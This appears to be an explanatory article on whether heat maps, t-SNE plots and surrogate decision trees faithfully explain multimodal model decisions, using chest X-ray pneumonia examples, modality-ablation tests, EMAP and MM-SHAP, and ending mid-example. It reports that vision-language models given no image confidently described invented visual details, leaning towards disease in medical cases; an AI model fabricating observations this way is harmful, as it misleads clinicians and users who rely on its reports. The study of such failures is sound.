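# Whether heat maps, t-SNE plots and decision trees faithfully explain the decisions of multimodal models

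## What each picture claims, and what makes an explanation faithful

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that produces one output from two or more kinds of input (modalities), usually an image and a text, such as a photograph and a question about it, or an X-ray and a doctor's note. A model that takes such a pair and answers in text is called a vision-language model, or VLM. These models have millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and nobody can read the reason for a particular answer directly from them. Developers therefore show users a picture instead, which may be a heat map that colours the input by supposed importance, a t-SNE plot that shows the model's internal representations as dots on a plane, or a small decision tree that imitates the model's answers.

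Heat maps, t-SNE plots and decision trees are all easy to take in, which is part of the problem. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn that a striking graphic can make people feel strongly that they understand its subject, whether or not the graphic is accurate.

### Where the image and the text meet

A typical VLM has three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into an embedding, the list of numbers by which a model represents an input internally. A projector, usually a small network, converts those lists into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model then processes patches and words together and writes the answer. In the version that *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) sets out, the projector converts every patch separately, and the language model treats the results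 as if they were words. For an image $x$ and a question $q$ the whole model computes

$$f\big([\,P(E(x))\,;\,\mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big),$$

where $E$ is the image encoder, $P$ the projector, $f$ the language model and $\mathrm{emb}$ the step that turns words into embeddings. The semicolon joins the two sequences end to end.

The streams can also meet deeper in the model. *Parameter Efficient Multimodal Instruction Tuning for Romanian Vision Language Models* (2025) describes how Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision has extra cross-attention layers after every four layers of its language model. In these layers, each position in the text computes a weight for every image patch and takes in the patches in proportion to those weights. Painting the weights over the image produces an attention map, one kind of heat map. In the designs that *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) calls hierarchical,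 each input passes through its own network and the results join only later.

None of this wiring forces a model to use both inputs. In the first design, the language model has already been trained on text alone, and it will produce a fluent answer whatever arrives from the projector. The diagram shows that the image could have influenced the answer, but it takes a test to find out whether it did for a given patient.

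### Three pictures, three questions

A heat map, or saliency map, is meant to show which parts of a single input mattered to the model's output. An attribution method gives every pixel, patch or word an importance score, and software overlays the scores on the input as colours. Leavitt and Morcos give the example of a map that colours a cat's ears, which a reader takes to mean that the ears contributed most to the network's answer of "cat".

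A t-SNE plot is meant to show which cases in a collection the model represents similarly. Each case's embedding is a point in a space of perhaps hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and t-SNE places these points on a plane so that near neighbours tend to stay near each other. The plot need not use the model's output. If pneumonia patients and healthy people form two separate clusters, this suggests at best that the embeddings contain information that distinguishes the two groups, which later layers may or may not use.

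A surrogate tree is a decision tree trained on the model's answers instead of the true ones. It provides a short rule that reproduces the model's outputs, such as "cough in the note and age over 60, therefore pneumonia". Its fidelity is the share of cases on which the tree and the model give the same answer. The procedure uses nothing from inside the model, so a very different rule that gave the same answers would score just as well.

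*Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (Dang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sorts explanation methods partly by what they examine, from the input data through embeddings to single neurons and layers. In that scheme, heat maps belong with the inputs and t-SNE plots with the embeddings, while a surrogate tree is outside the model. Kibria and colleagues describe a model that combines chemical properties with electron-density data, whose developers presented both a t-SNE plot of the different binding types and heat maps. The two show different things, so one does little to corroborate the other. For example, clear clusters in the t-SNE plot are not evidence that the heat maps highlight the right areas.

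### Faithful, plausible, accurate

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. It can have either property without the other. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasons. In this case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

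Accuracy is how often the model's answers are right, which is separate from whether an explanation is faithful. A faithful explanation of a bad model should show the model's flaws.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, give a real example, though their models take only images. They trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images carried the pneumonia label, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. A separate network learned to tell the hospitals apart, and its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. The token is informative because the hospital helps predict the label, even though it would look absurd as an explanation of a medical finding. Ranking patients by hospital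 alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The pneumonia network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

The heat map alone did not establish the shortcut. It came from the hospital-detecting network, and Zech and colleagues had normalised it to show only the most influential regions. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Covering the token would probably have hidden very little information about the hospital, so this useful map was only partly faithful. Better evidence came from training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network scored 0.739 on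 them and 0.732 on Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana. Hospital also accounted for more of the variation in the images' embeddings than pneumonia did, so distinct clusters on a plot of such embeddings could represent hospitals and have little to do with diagnosis.

The opposite case is harder to notice. Suppose a good model correctly reports pneumonia because of a faint shadow behind the heart, but the attribution method mostly traces edges, so the heat map outlines the ribs and lung borders. The radiologist sees colour on the lungs next to a correct answer and has no reason to look again. Leavitt and Morcos regard this as a general hazard of methods that rely on gradients (the sensitivity of the output to small changes in each pixel). Such methods naturally emphasise edges, which also attract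 people's attention, so the map can match what a person expects regardless of what the model did.

Better user performance doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their performance improves. The explanation is useful but, by design, has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness. They also exclude human-made "correct" explanations, because those record what the model should have relied on.

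That rule is stricter than common practice. Kibria and colleagues reviewed 55 publications from 2020 to January 2024 and counted 18 that measured faithfulness in some way. But they included studies that scored explanations by overlap with human-labelled answers, which measures plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. Fewer than 18 must therefore have tested what drove the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to judge faithfulness by degree, asking whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model and task, or at least for a particular type of input. An explanation simpler than the model loses information and will be wrong on some inputs, and they call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn".

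Heat maps rely on an assumption that suits multimodal models particularly badly. Jacovi and Goldberg, who record it without endorsing it, call it the linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently. Suppose the left side of the chest is white in an X-ray, and a note reads "left lung removed in 2019". The whiteness is expected given the note but would be alarming without it. The pixels have no fixed importance that a map could show, because part of the output depends on the combination of image and note (a cross-modal interaction). A heat map may still be a fair summary where such interactions are weak, but someone has to check first that they are.

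### The lungs and the cough

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) gives the example of a model that takes a chest X-ray and a clinical note and reports pneumonia. The usual tools produce a heat map that colours cloudy areas of the lungs and a separate set of highlights that marks "cough" in the note. Doctors associate both signs with pneumonia, so both pictures look right.

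Two quite different models could produce these pictures. One combines the cloudy lungs with the reported symptom. The other relies on the word "cough" alone, because "cough" often came with a pneumonia label in the training data. The clinician cannot tell from the separate pictures which model is in use, partly because software commonly stretches the colour scale from the lowest to the highest score within one image, so some area turns red even if every pixel mattered very little. The clinician then assumes that the model checked the diagnosis against the X-ray.

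This is an illustration, and Agarwal reports no measurements from a real model. The details also differ in his diagram, where "common cold" is the decisive phrase and a clinician finds no sign of pneumonia in the X-ray. He argues that the failure is more than speculation and cites a review by Casey and colleagues, according to which some radiology systems predict disease from the wording of reports alone. But that review covers language processing of radiology reports, so it is weak support for a claim about models that also receive the image. The example shows what two separate pictures leave unexplained, but establishing how often real models behave this way requires other evidence.

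*Computer-aided diagnostic for classifying chest X-ray images using deep ensemble learning* studies image-only networks with recall near 1 on pneumonia. Most of the colour in its heat maps falls inside the lungs, and the study concludes from this that the various marks outside the lungs were not decisive. That would follow if the maps were faithful. The study also compares the coloured places with findings that experts had marked, but agreement with experts shows only that the maps are plausible.

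### From a picture to a prediction

An auditor first restates the picture as a prediction that could fail, such as "Hiding the coloured part of the lungs will change the answer", which takes only minutes to test. "The model looked at the lungs" is inadequate because it is hard to say what observation would contradict it.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers had rarely taken this step in the neighbouring field of agents that learn to play video games. They collected 46 claims that published papers had supported with heat maps. In all 46, the researchers took the coloured areas to show the agent's focus. In 40 they also explained its behaviour, and in 3 they provided further experimental evidence. It is unclear what experiment could refute one of the claims, that an agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

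Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for explanations: these objects are salient, therefore the agent has learned this representation, which results in this behaviour. Their main example is Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. A heat map strongly highlighted a gap in the wall, and a popular explanation was that agents learn to aim at such tunnels. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel to a new position. When they mirrored the brick pattern, the pattern of highlighting did not carry over.

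For the pneumonia model, let $f(x)$ be the probability that it assigns to pneumonia. Agarwal states two conditions that the highlights on either input should meet:

$$|f(x)-f(x^{\text{remove}})|\ \ge\ \epsilon^{\text{remove}}, \qquad |f(x)-f(x^{\text{keep}})|\ \le\ \epsilon^{\text{keep}}.$$

$x^{\text{remove}}$ is the case with the highlighted parts of one input removed, and $x^{\text{keep}}$ is the case with only those parts of that input kept. The other input is unchanged in both. The auditor should fix both thresholds beforehand, or almost any result will count as a pass. The first condition is needed because, if the model ignores the X-ray, the second holds for any heat map, since no change to the image affects the output.

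The other two pictures allow the same treatment, though what they predict is different.

| Picture | What a reader tends to conclude | A prediction that could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat map with colour on the lungs | The cloudy area led to the answer | Hiding that area lowers the probability of pneumonia, and by more than hiding an equal area elsewhere |
| t-SNE plot with a pneumonia island | The model represents these patients alike | In the original embeddings they are also nearer to each other than to the rest, even within a single hospital |
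| Surrogate tree that splits first on "cough" | The model goes by that word | Tree and model agree on new patients, and deleting "cough" changes the model's answer |

To test Agarwal's two possibilities, an auditor can start with a patient whose X-ray shows a cloudy area, replace that X-ray with a clear one from a healthy person, and leave the note unchanged. If the model needs both signs, the probability of pneumonia should fall. If it still reports pneumonia, the coloured lungs were not necessary for the answer. Either sign might still be enough on its own, so the auditor needs a second run with the original X-ray restored and "cough" deleted from the note. The model will still report pneumonia if either sign is enough, but not if it relies on the word alone.

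## Check first whether the model used both inputs

Replacing one patient's X-ray tests only one answer. An auditor should run the same kind of test on a few hundred cases before opening any heat map, because software can draw a heat map over an image that the model ignored. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) computed attention maps for a chest X-ray model that gave the same answer from text alone in 99.1% of cases.

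Ordinary training can produce such a model. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compares the best possible model with the best one whose answers never change with the image. Their losses (the loss is the penalty for wrong predictions, which training reduces) differ by

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{text}})-\mathcal{L}(\theta^*)=\beta(D),$$

where $\theta^*$ is the best model, $\theta_{\text{text}}$ is the one that ignores images, and $\beta(D)$ is the information that the images in the dataset $D$ carry about the answers once the questions are known. If the questions mostly give the answers away, $\beta(D)$ is close to zero, and ignoring the images costs almost nothing. The language model's earlier training on text adds to the problem, because answers that are good from the start leave little error from which the image side could learn.

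### Five runs for each case

The auditor runs the model on every case with both inputs, with the image alone, with the text alone and with neither, and then once more with the image replaced by one from a different case. For the pneumonia model, the text is the doctor's note. The question "Does this patient have pneumonia?" stays in every run, since the model has no task without it. In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) conclude that comparing accuracy with and without an input is more informative about the task than about the model. Their example is LXMERT, an older model that answers questions about photographs, which got 31% of questions right without the image and 8% without the question. This difference is unsurprising, because a question such as "How many...?" at least reveals that the answer is a number.

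For each run, the auditor counts how often the answer differs from the one with both inputs. Many researchers measure lost accuracy instead:

$$V=\mathrm{Acc}(\text{image},\text{text})-\mathrm{Acc}(\varnothing,\text{text}).$$

Parcalabescu and Frank object that this measure fails on wrong answers. Suppose the model misreads an X-ray and gets the diagnosis wrong. It may well be wrong without the X-ray too, for a different reason. Then $V=0$ even though the X-ray caused the original error, so the measure misses the kind of case that error analysis needs to find.

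Counting changed answers still misses smaller shifts. For yes/no questions, the auditor can record the answer margin, $m=\log p(\text{yes})-\log p(\text{no})$. A margin of 0 means both answers are equally likely, and a margin of 2.0 means "yes" is about seven times as likely as "no". In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) gave a chest X-ray and its written report to MedGemma-27B, a medical VLM, and then swapped the X-ray for one from another study. In the first version of their test, the swap changed 4.7% of answers but moved the margin by more than 0.5 in 32.2% of trials. So the image often had some influence on the model without changing its answer.

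These runs also help decide which heat maps are worth testing. *AnswerMap* (2026) deletes the whole image, sorts the correctly answered questions by whether the answer stays the same, and tests its maps separately on the two groups. If deleting the whole image doesn't change an answer, hiding one patch rarely will, however good the map is.

### What to put in place of the image

The simplest replacement is no image at all, but VLMs often answer as if they had received one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models visual questions in 20 categories without the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. In medical cases, these descriptions leaned towards disease. A run without the image is therefore not a neutral baseline, because the model may invent likely image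 content. GPT-5.1 also scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess, so the auditor should keep the prompt the same and remove only the image.

A blank image avoids some of these problems, but it can still affect the answer itself. A model asked whether a photograph shows a dog can correctly change its answer from "yes" to "no" when the photograph is replaced with a black rectangle. An X-ray model's answer may change simply because a black image is so unlike anything in its training data. Either change would look like reliance on the original image.

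Blurring an image or adding noise to it leaves some information behind. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open VLMs on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. With an equal mixture of image and random noise, the models still scored between 0.78 and 0.93, compared with 0.50 to 0.57 with no image. If moderate noise doesn't change an answer, the model may not have needed fine detail. Heavy noise can lower scores slightly more than removing the image does. At three-quarters noise, Gemma-3-12B scored 0.54, compared with 0.57 with no image.

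Replacing the image with another patient's keeps the input realistic, but the new image may show the same finding, in which case the answer should stay the same. In the Modalens test, 3,180 of the 3,199 replacement images came from the same patient, and the swap changed the label of the finding in question in only 9,347 of 44,786 trials. The auditor can avoid this problem by choosing replacements for which the correct answer is different.

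Swapping can also create impossible patients, such as one whose note describes a removed left lung but whose X-ray shows two healthy lungs. It also doesn't work when the task is to decide whether an image and a caption match. As Parcalabescu and Frank point out, a model that correctly rejects a mismatched pair should still reject it after the swap. The unchanged answer makes the image look unimportant, even though the model compared it with the caption.

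Each replacement introduces a different error, so it is worth using at least two. Deleting the input and swapping in one from an example with a different correct answer make a good pair, because the same artefact is unlikely to affect both.

### Two models with the same heat maps

Suppose two pneumonia models receive the same X-ray and note, and the auditor records these answer margins:

| Input | Model A | Model B |
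| --- | --- | --- |
| Image and text | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Image only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Text only | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The cross-modal interaction is what remains of the full margin after subtracting what each input contributes alone:

$$I=m(\text{both})-m(\text{image})-m(\text{text})+m(\text{neither}).$$

The last term adds the starting point back once, because subtracting both single-input margins removes it twice. For Model A, $I=2.0-0.2-1.9+0=-0.1$. For Model B, $I=2.0-0.2-0.3+0=1.5$. Model A gets almost all of its margin from the note, while most of Model B's margin appears only when it has both inputs.

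Separate heat maps for the image and the text can completely hide how little a model used one of them. Suppose that in both Model A and Model B, the X-ray's whole effect comes from one cloudy patch and the note's from the word "cough". Masking the patch lowers Model A's margin by 0.1 and Model B's by 1.7, while deleting "cough" lowers both by 1.8. If the software scales each map to its own maximum, both models show one bright red patch and one bright red word.

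A colour scale shared by image and text would show that Model A relies almost entirely on one input, since an effect of 0.1 would be nearly invisible beside one of 1.8. It would not explain why Model B's two effects add up to 3.5 when the full margin is only 2.0. The sum is larger because both effects include the same interaction of 1.5, so it is counted twice.

The interaction alone does not measure how much a model uses its inputs. A model that gets 1.0 from the image and 1.0 from the text uses both, but its interaction is zero. If either input alone is enough to reach 2.0, the interaction is $2.0-2.0-2.0+0=-2.0$. Deleting the X-ray from that second model's input changes nothing, so an auditor who tried only that would wrongly conclude that the model cannot use images. Running the model on the image alone shows that it can. The interaction also depends on the scale, because effects that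 add up exactly as margins generally do not add up as probabilities. The auditor should choose one scale beforehand and keep to it.

### EMAP: remove the interaction and see what is lost

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, measure interaction over a whole dataset without blank inputs. Their method, empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), replaces the model's scores with the closest scores that are a sum of one part for the text and one part for the image. For $N$ cases with texts $t_i$ and images $v_i$, the new score is

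$$\hat f(t_i,v_i)=\frac1N\sum_{j}f(t_i,v_j)+\frac1N\sum_{j}f(t_j,v_i)-\frac1{N^2}\sum_{j,k}f(t_j,v_k).$$

The first term is the text's average score across all the images, and the second is the image's average score across all the texts. The third is the overall average, which the first two terms both contain. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive scores come closer to the model's own in squared error.

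The paper gives a small example with three cases. The second case scores 3.0. Its text scores 0.8 and 1.1 with the other two images, so it averages about 1.63 across all three images. Its image scores 0.3 and −0.1 with the other two texts, so it averages about 1.07 across all three texts. The overall average is 0.6, so the projected score is $1.63+1.07-0.6=2.1$. The 0.9 difference between the original and projected scores depends on pairing that particular text with that particular image.

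The auditor then compares the accuracy of the original scores with that of the projected ones. Computing the projection for $N$ cases takes $N^2$ model runs, or 250,000 for 500 cases. When the full test set is too large, Hessel and Lee suggest using repeated samples of about 500 cases.

They first tested EMAP on control tasks that they knew required interaction between the inputs. On artificial data whose labels depended on multiplying the two inputs, a neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to guessing. LXMERT fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA2, a set of questions about photographs that its creators had balanced to require both inputs. Always giving the most common answer would score 23.4%.

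The results were very different on seven tasks built from social media posts, which nobody had balanced in this way. On six of them, EMAP made essentially no difference to the best model's score. On one of these, a Twitter sentiment task, a model that could combine image and text scored 80.9%, against 76.1% for a simple additive model. The projected version of the better model still scored 80.7%, so almost none of the improvement came from interaction between image and text, although many researchers would take the gap as evidence that it did. The score fell noticeably, by 2.4 points, only on the seventh task, which was about how an image relates to the text of a tweet.

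However, a model may still depend on how its two inputs combine even if EMAP leaves its accuracy unchanged. Hessel and Lee note that with one yes/no feature in each input, additive scores can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules. One of these is "report pneumonia only if the lungs are cloudy and the note mentions a cough". Suppose a model gives a score of 1 when both signs are present and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. EMAP changes these scores to 0.75 for both signs, 0.25 for one sign and −0.25 for neither. With a cut-off of 0.5, every answer stays the same, although neither sign raises the original model's score without the other. To find out whether the model needs both signs, an auditor has to compare the scores as well as the accuracy.

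### MM-SHAP: divide the output between the inputs

Parcalabescu and Frank's MM-SHAP gives each input a percentage share of a single output. It treats every word and image patch as a player in a cooperative game and computes its Shapley value, the average change in the output when that player joins a random selection of the others:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,n\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{j\})-f(S)\big].$$

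Here $n$ is the number of words and patches, and $f(S)$ is the output when the model receives only those in $S$. The text's share is then

$$\text{T-SHAP}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|+\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|},$$

and the image has the rest. Absolute values keep a word that argues for "yes" from cancelling one that argues for "no". The number of selections doubles with every word or patch, so Parcalabescu and Frank sample $2n+1$ of them at random. They hide a patch by setting its pixels to zero, which means that MM-SHAP has the same weakness as any test with blank images.

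A simplified version of MM-SHAP treats each input as one player. In Model A, the image adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, for an average of 0.15. The text averages 1.85, or 92.5% of the total. In Model B, the image gets 0.95 and the text 1.05, a text share of 52.5%. MM-SHAP therefore separates the two models clearly. However, it splits Model B's interaction equally between image and text, so a purely additive model with contributions of 0.95 and 1.05 would get the same shares. EMAP is better at finding interaction, while MM-SHAP is better at finding an input that hardly matters.

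Models differ in which input they rely on more. On VALSE, a benchmark of captions with small deliberate errors, the text's average share was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF. Two earlier groups had disagreed about whether such models rely more on text or images, which Parcalabescu and Frank attribute to the groups' accuracy-based measures.

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) applied MM-SHAP to four VLMs that write their answers word by word, each with 7 billion weights. They computed the text and image shares for each generated word and averaged them over the answer. On 100 questions about photographs, the text's share ranged from 85% to 97%.

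These shares don't show that the models ignored the images. The text includes the question and the instructions, which any competent model must use, and mPLUG-Owl3, the model with the 85% share, answered 86% of the questions correctly. There is no obvious percentage at which an auditor should start to worry. The shares are more useful for comparing models on the same cases, or for finding individual cases where the image's share falls sharply.

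The same study found that images mattered more when the models explained their answers than when they produced the answers. For BakLLaVA, one of the four models, the text's share fell from 87% for the answer to 63% for an explanation written afterwards. A heat map computed from the explanation would therefore exaggerate the image's role in the answer.

### How many answers survive without the image

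Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) on six well-known benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on average. Individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top of that range.

These percentages include lucky guesses. A model that scores 90% on two-option questions with the images, and guesses at random without them, would still keep 56% of its accuracy. But guessing cannot explain another of their results. They trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion weights, on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On questions it had not seen, it beat all the leading multimodal models they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the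 questions must contain a lot of information about the answers, but this result doesn't show whether the multimodal models used the same clues.

Other benchmarks have the same weakness to varying degrees. *MMGist* (2026) sampled eight answers to each question without its image and measured accuracies of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of questions. That figure is a poor guide to any single model, since five independent guesses at a four-option question would include a correct answer about 76% of the time. The range across its ten subject areas is more informative, with the image adding between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points of accuracy.

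Some question sets do require the image. Lan and colleagues' seven models scored 0.94 to 0.98 on POPE with the images and little better than guessing without them. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that open models answered 40–69% of its basic questions with the image and 5–9% of them without it. How much a model needs the image evidently depends heavily on the questions, so a public benchmark result may not hold for a hospital's own cases.

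A model that gives the same answer with and without the image may have read it from the image in the first case and guessed it from the question in the second. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares paired responses in this way and treats the result as a proxy, because the output alone doesn't show whether a model ignored an image it received. Swapping in an image with a different correct answer is a more decisive test. If the model keeps its old answer, it did not read that answer from the new image.

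### The wrong part of the image, and images that add nothing

A model can pass all these checks and still use the wrong part of the image. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained took only images as input, so it certainly used them, but much of its apparent skill came from recognising which hospital an image came from.

Lan and colleagues found something similar in VLMs. For questions about objects that were in the picture, they blacked out exactly the object's pixels. The share of "yes" answers on POPE fell only from 0.93–0.99 to 0.67–0.94. Some of those answers may be sensible, since a black shape in the outline of a dog still suggests a dog. Covering the whole rectangle around the object lowered the share further, to 0.44–0.84. In a harder test, they used an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one, so the correct answer was "no". Six models still answered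 "yes" in 27–63% of cases. The models needed an image to do well on POPE, but the rest of the scene was often enough for them to answer "yes".

The Modalens results suggest that a changed answer does not necessarily mean the model used the X-ray well. With the report present, swapping the X-ray changed the answer on 4.30% of trials where the finding's label changed and on 4.81% of trials where it did not. If the model had been responding to the finding itself, its answer should have changed much more often when the label changed. The labels come from written reports, so some will be wrong, but these errors are unlikely to explain the whole result.

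Ignoring an image can also be reasonable, because a model can answer correctly without the X-ray when the report already states the answer. In their main test, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues instructed MedGemma to answer yes or no. Swapping the X-ray changed 20.94% of answers when the model had no report, which shows it could respond to images, but only 4.26% when it had one.

Even the figure without the report needs careful interpretation, because a model can be insensitive to the image without relying on text. In the first version of the test, when MedGemma had no report, it answered "yes" on at least 97.8% of trials for five of the 14 questions, so swapping the X-ray could change few of those answers.

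Relying on the report is dangerous when the report is wrong or describes an older scan. The auditor can test for this with cases where the report and the X-ray are known to disagree. A warning in the prompt is unlikely to solve the problem. When Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues told MedGemma that the report might be wrong and might not describe the image, the share of answers that changed with the X-ray went from 1.22% to 1.50% in a smaller version of the test, a difference that could easily be chance.

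## How heat maps are computed, and the randomisation tests

If a model uses its images, a heat map might show which parts matter. But attribution methods measure different things, so two correctly written programs can colour the same X-ray in contradictory ways. An auditor needs to know what a score means under a given method before asking whether the map is faithful.

Every method here except the simplest attention maps starts from a single number $f(x)$ that represents the output, such as the answer margin from the previous section or the logit of one word (the model's raw score for the word, before conversion to a probability). Let $x_j$ be one part of the input, such as a pixel, an image patch or a word, and let $\phi_j$ be its score on the map.

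### Maps from gradients

The plain gradient is the simplest score:

$$\phi_j=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}.$$

The gradient with respect to a pixel's value $x_j$ measures how quickly the output would change if $x_j$ changed very slightly and everything else stayed the same. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies the gradient by $x_j$. Gradient maps tend to look speckled, so SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps.

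A model can be so sure of an answer that no small change affects it, in which case the gradient is close to zero everywhere. Integrated gradients (IG) is a way around this. It starts from a baseline input $x'$, usually a black image, moves in a straight line to the real image, and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\phi_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha.$$

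The scores always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness, so each score is a share of the difference between the model's outputs for the real image and the baseline. The factor in front of the integral is zero wherever a pixel matches the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero however the model uses it. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so a pocket of air around a collapsed lung may get almost no colour even if the model relies on it.

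Guided backpropagation alters the gradient itself. Software works out a gradient backwards from the output, one layer at a time. Many networks contain ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, and the ordinary gradient passes back only through units that were active. Guided backpropagation also discards every negative gradient that it meets:

$$R^{l}=\mathbf 1[h^{l}>0]\;\mathbf 1[R^{l+1}>0]\;R^{l+1}.$$

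Here $R^{l+1}$ is the signal arriving from the layer above, $h^l$ is the unit's activation, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The maps are crisp and attractive, but they are no longer the gradient of the model's output, and their scores are hard to interpret.

Grad-CAM gives a coarser map. It was designed for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, so that each filter $k$ produces a grid of responses $A^k$. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the $Z$ positions in each grid and uses the result to weight the filters:

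$$\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}},\qquad \phi_{uv}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_kA^k_{uv}\Big).$$

In a Grad-CAM heat map, a location gets a high value if the filters that raise the answer's score respond strongly there. The grid of values usually comes from the last convolutional layer and may be very small, so software stretches it to cover the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

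### Maps from attention

The language model in a VLM is a transformer, a network whose layers let each position in a sequence take in information from other positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and every head computes a table of weights:

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

$Q$ and $K$ each hold a list of $d$ numbers for every position, and the weight $A_{ij}$ is large when list $i$ in $Q$ matches list $j$ in $K$. The softmax makes all the weights positive and scales each row to add up to 1. A raw attention map colours each image patch by its weight in the row for the position that produces the answer.

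A large weight shows that a head took in a lot from a patch's position, but later layers may ignore what it took in. By the upper layers, that position also holds information from many other places. Attention rollout tries to trace the information back to the input by multiplying the tables of all $L$ layers:

$$\tilde A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\big(I+\bar A^{(l)}\big),\qquad \text{rollout}=\tilde A^{(L)}\cdots\tilde A^{(2)}\tilde A^{(1)}.$$

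$\bar A^{(l)}$ is the average over the heads in layer $l$. The identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connections, which carry each position's contents past the attention step unchanged.

Neither raw attention nor rollout uses $f$. The model has one set of attention weights at a given position, whichever answer the auditor wants to explain, so the maps for "yes" and "no" are identical.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, bring the answer back in. Their relevancy maps weight each attention table by its gradient and then update a running table $R$ at every layer. For ordinary self-attention the rule is

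$$\bar A=\operatorname{mean}_{h}\big[(\nabla A\odot A)^{+}\big],\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A R.$$

$\nabla A$ is the gradient of $f$ with respect to the attention weights, $\odot$ multiplies the tables entry by entry, the plus sign replaces negative values with zero, and the mean is over the heads $h$. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) describes the relevance between image and text as starting at zero and building up from the attention layers. Models with separate image and text streams need further, similar rules. Because the method drops negative values, evidence against the answer tends to disappear from the map. A clear patch of lung that lowers the probability of pneumonia may be as colourless as a patch that has no effect on it.

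### Maps from hiding parts of the input

Occlusion replaces one part of the input at a time and records the fall in the output:

$$\phi_j=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus j}).$$

The result is a causal map, and its scores have the plainest meaning of any in this group, although they depend on what goes in the gap. RISE hides many parts at once. It generates $N$ random masks $M_i$, each of which keeps any given part with probability $p$, and computes

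$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{Np}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_i)\,M_{ij}.$$

This is approximately the model's average output when part $j$ is visible. Both methods need only the model's outputs, so they work even when the developer does not release the weights. A single map can take hundreds or thousands of runs.

### One small model and several answers

Suppose a simplified pneumonia model has two inputs, where $x_1=1$ if the X-ray is cloudy and $x_2=1$ if the note mentions a cough. Its score is

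$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1+x_2,\ 1),$$

so either sign is enough for the maximum score of 1. The patient has both signs, and the baseline is a patient with neither.

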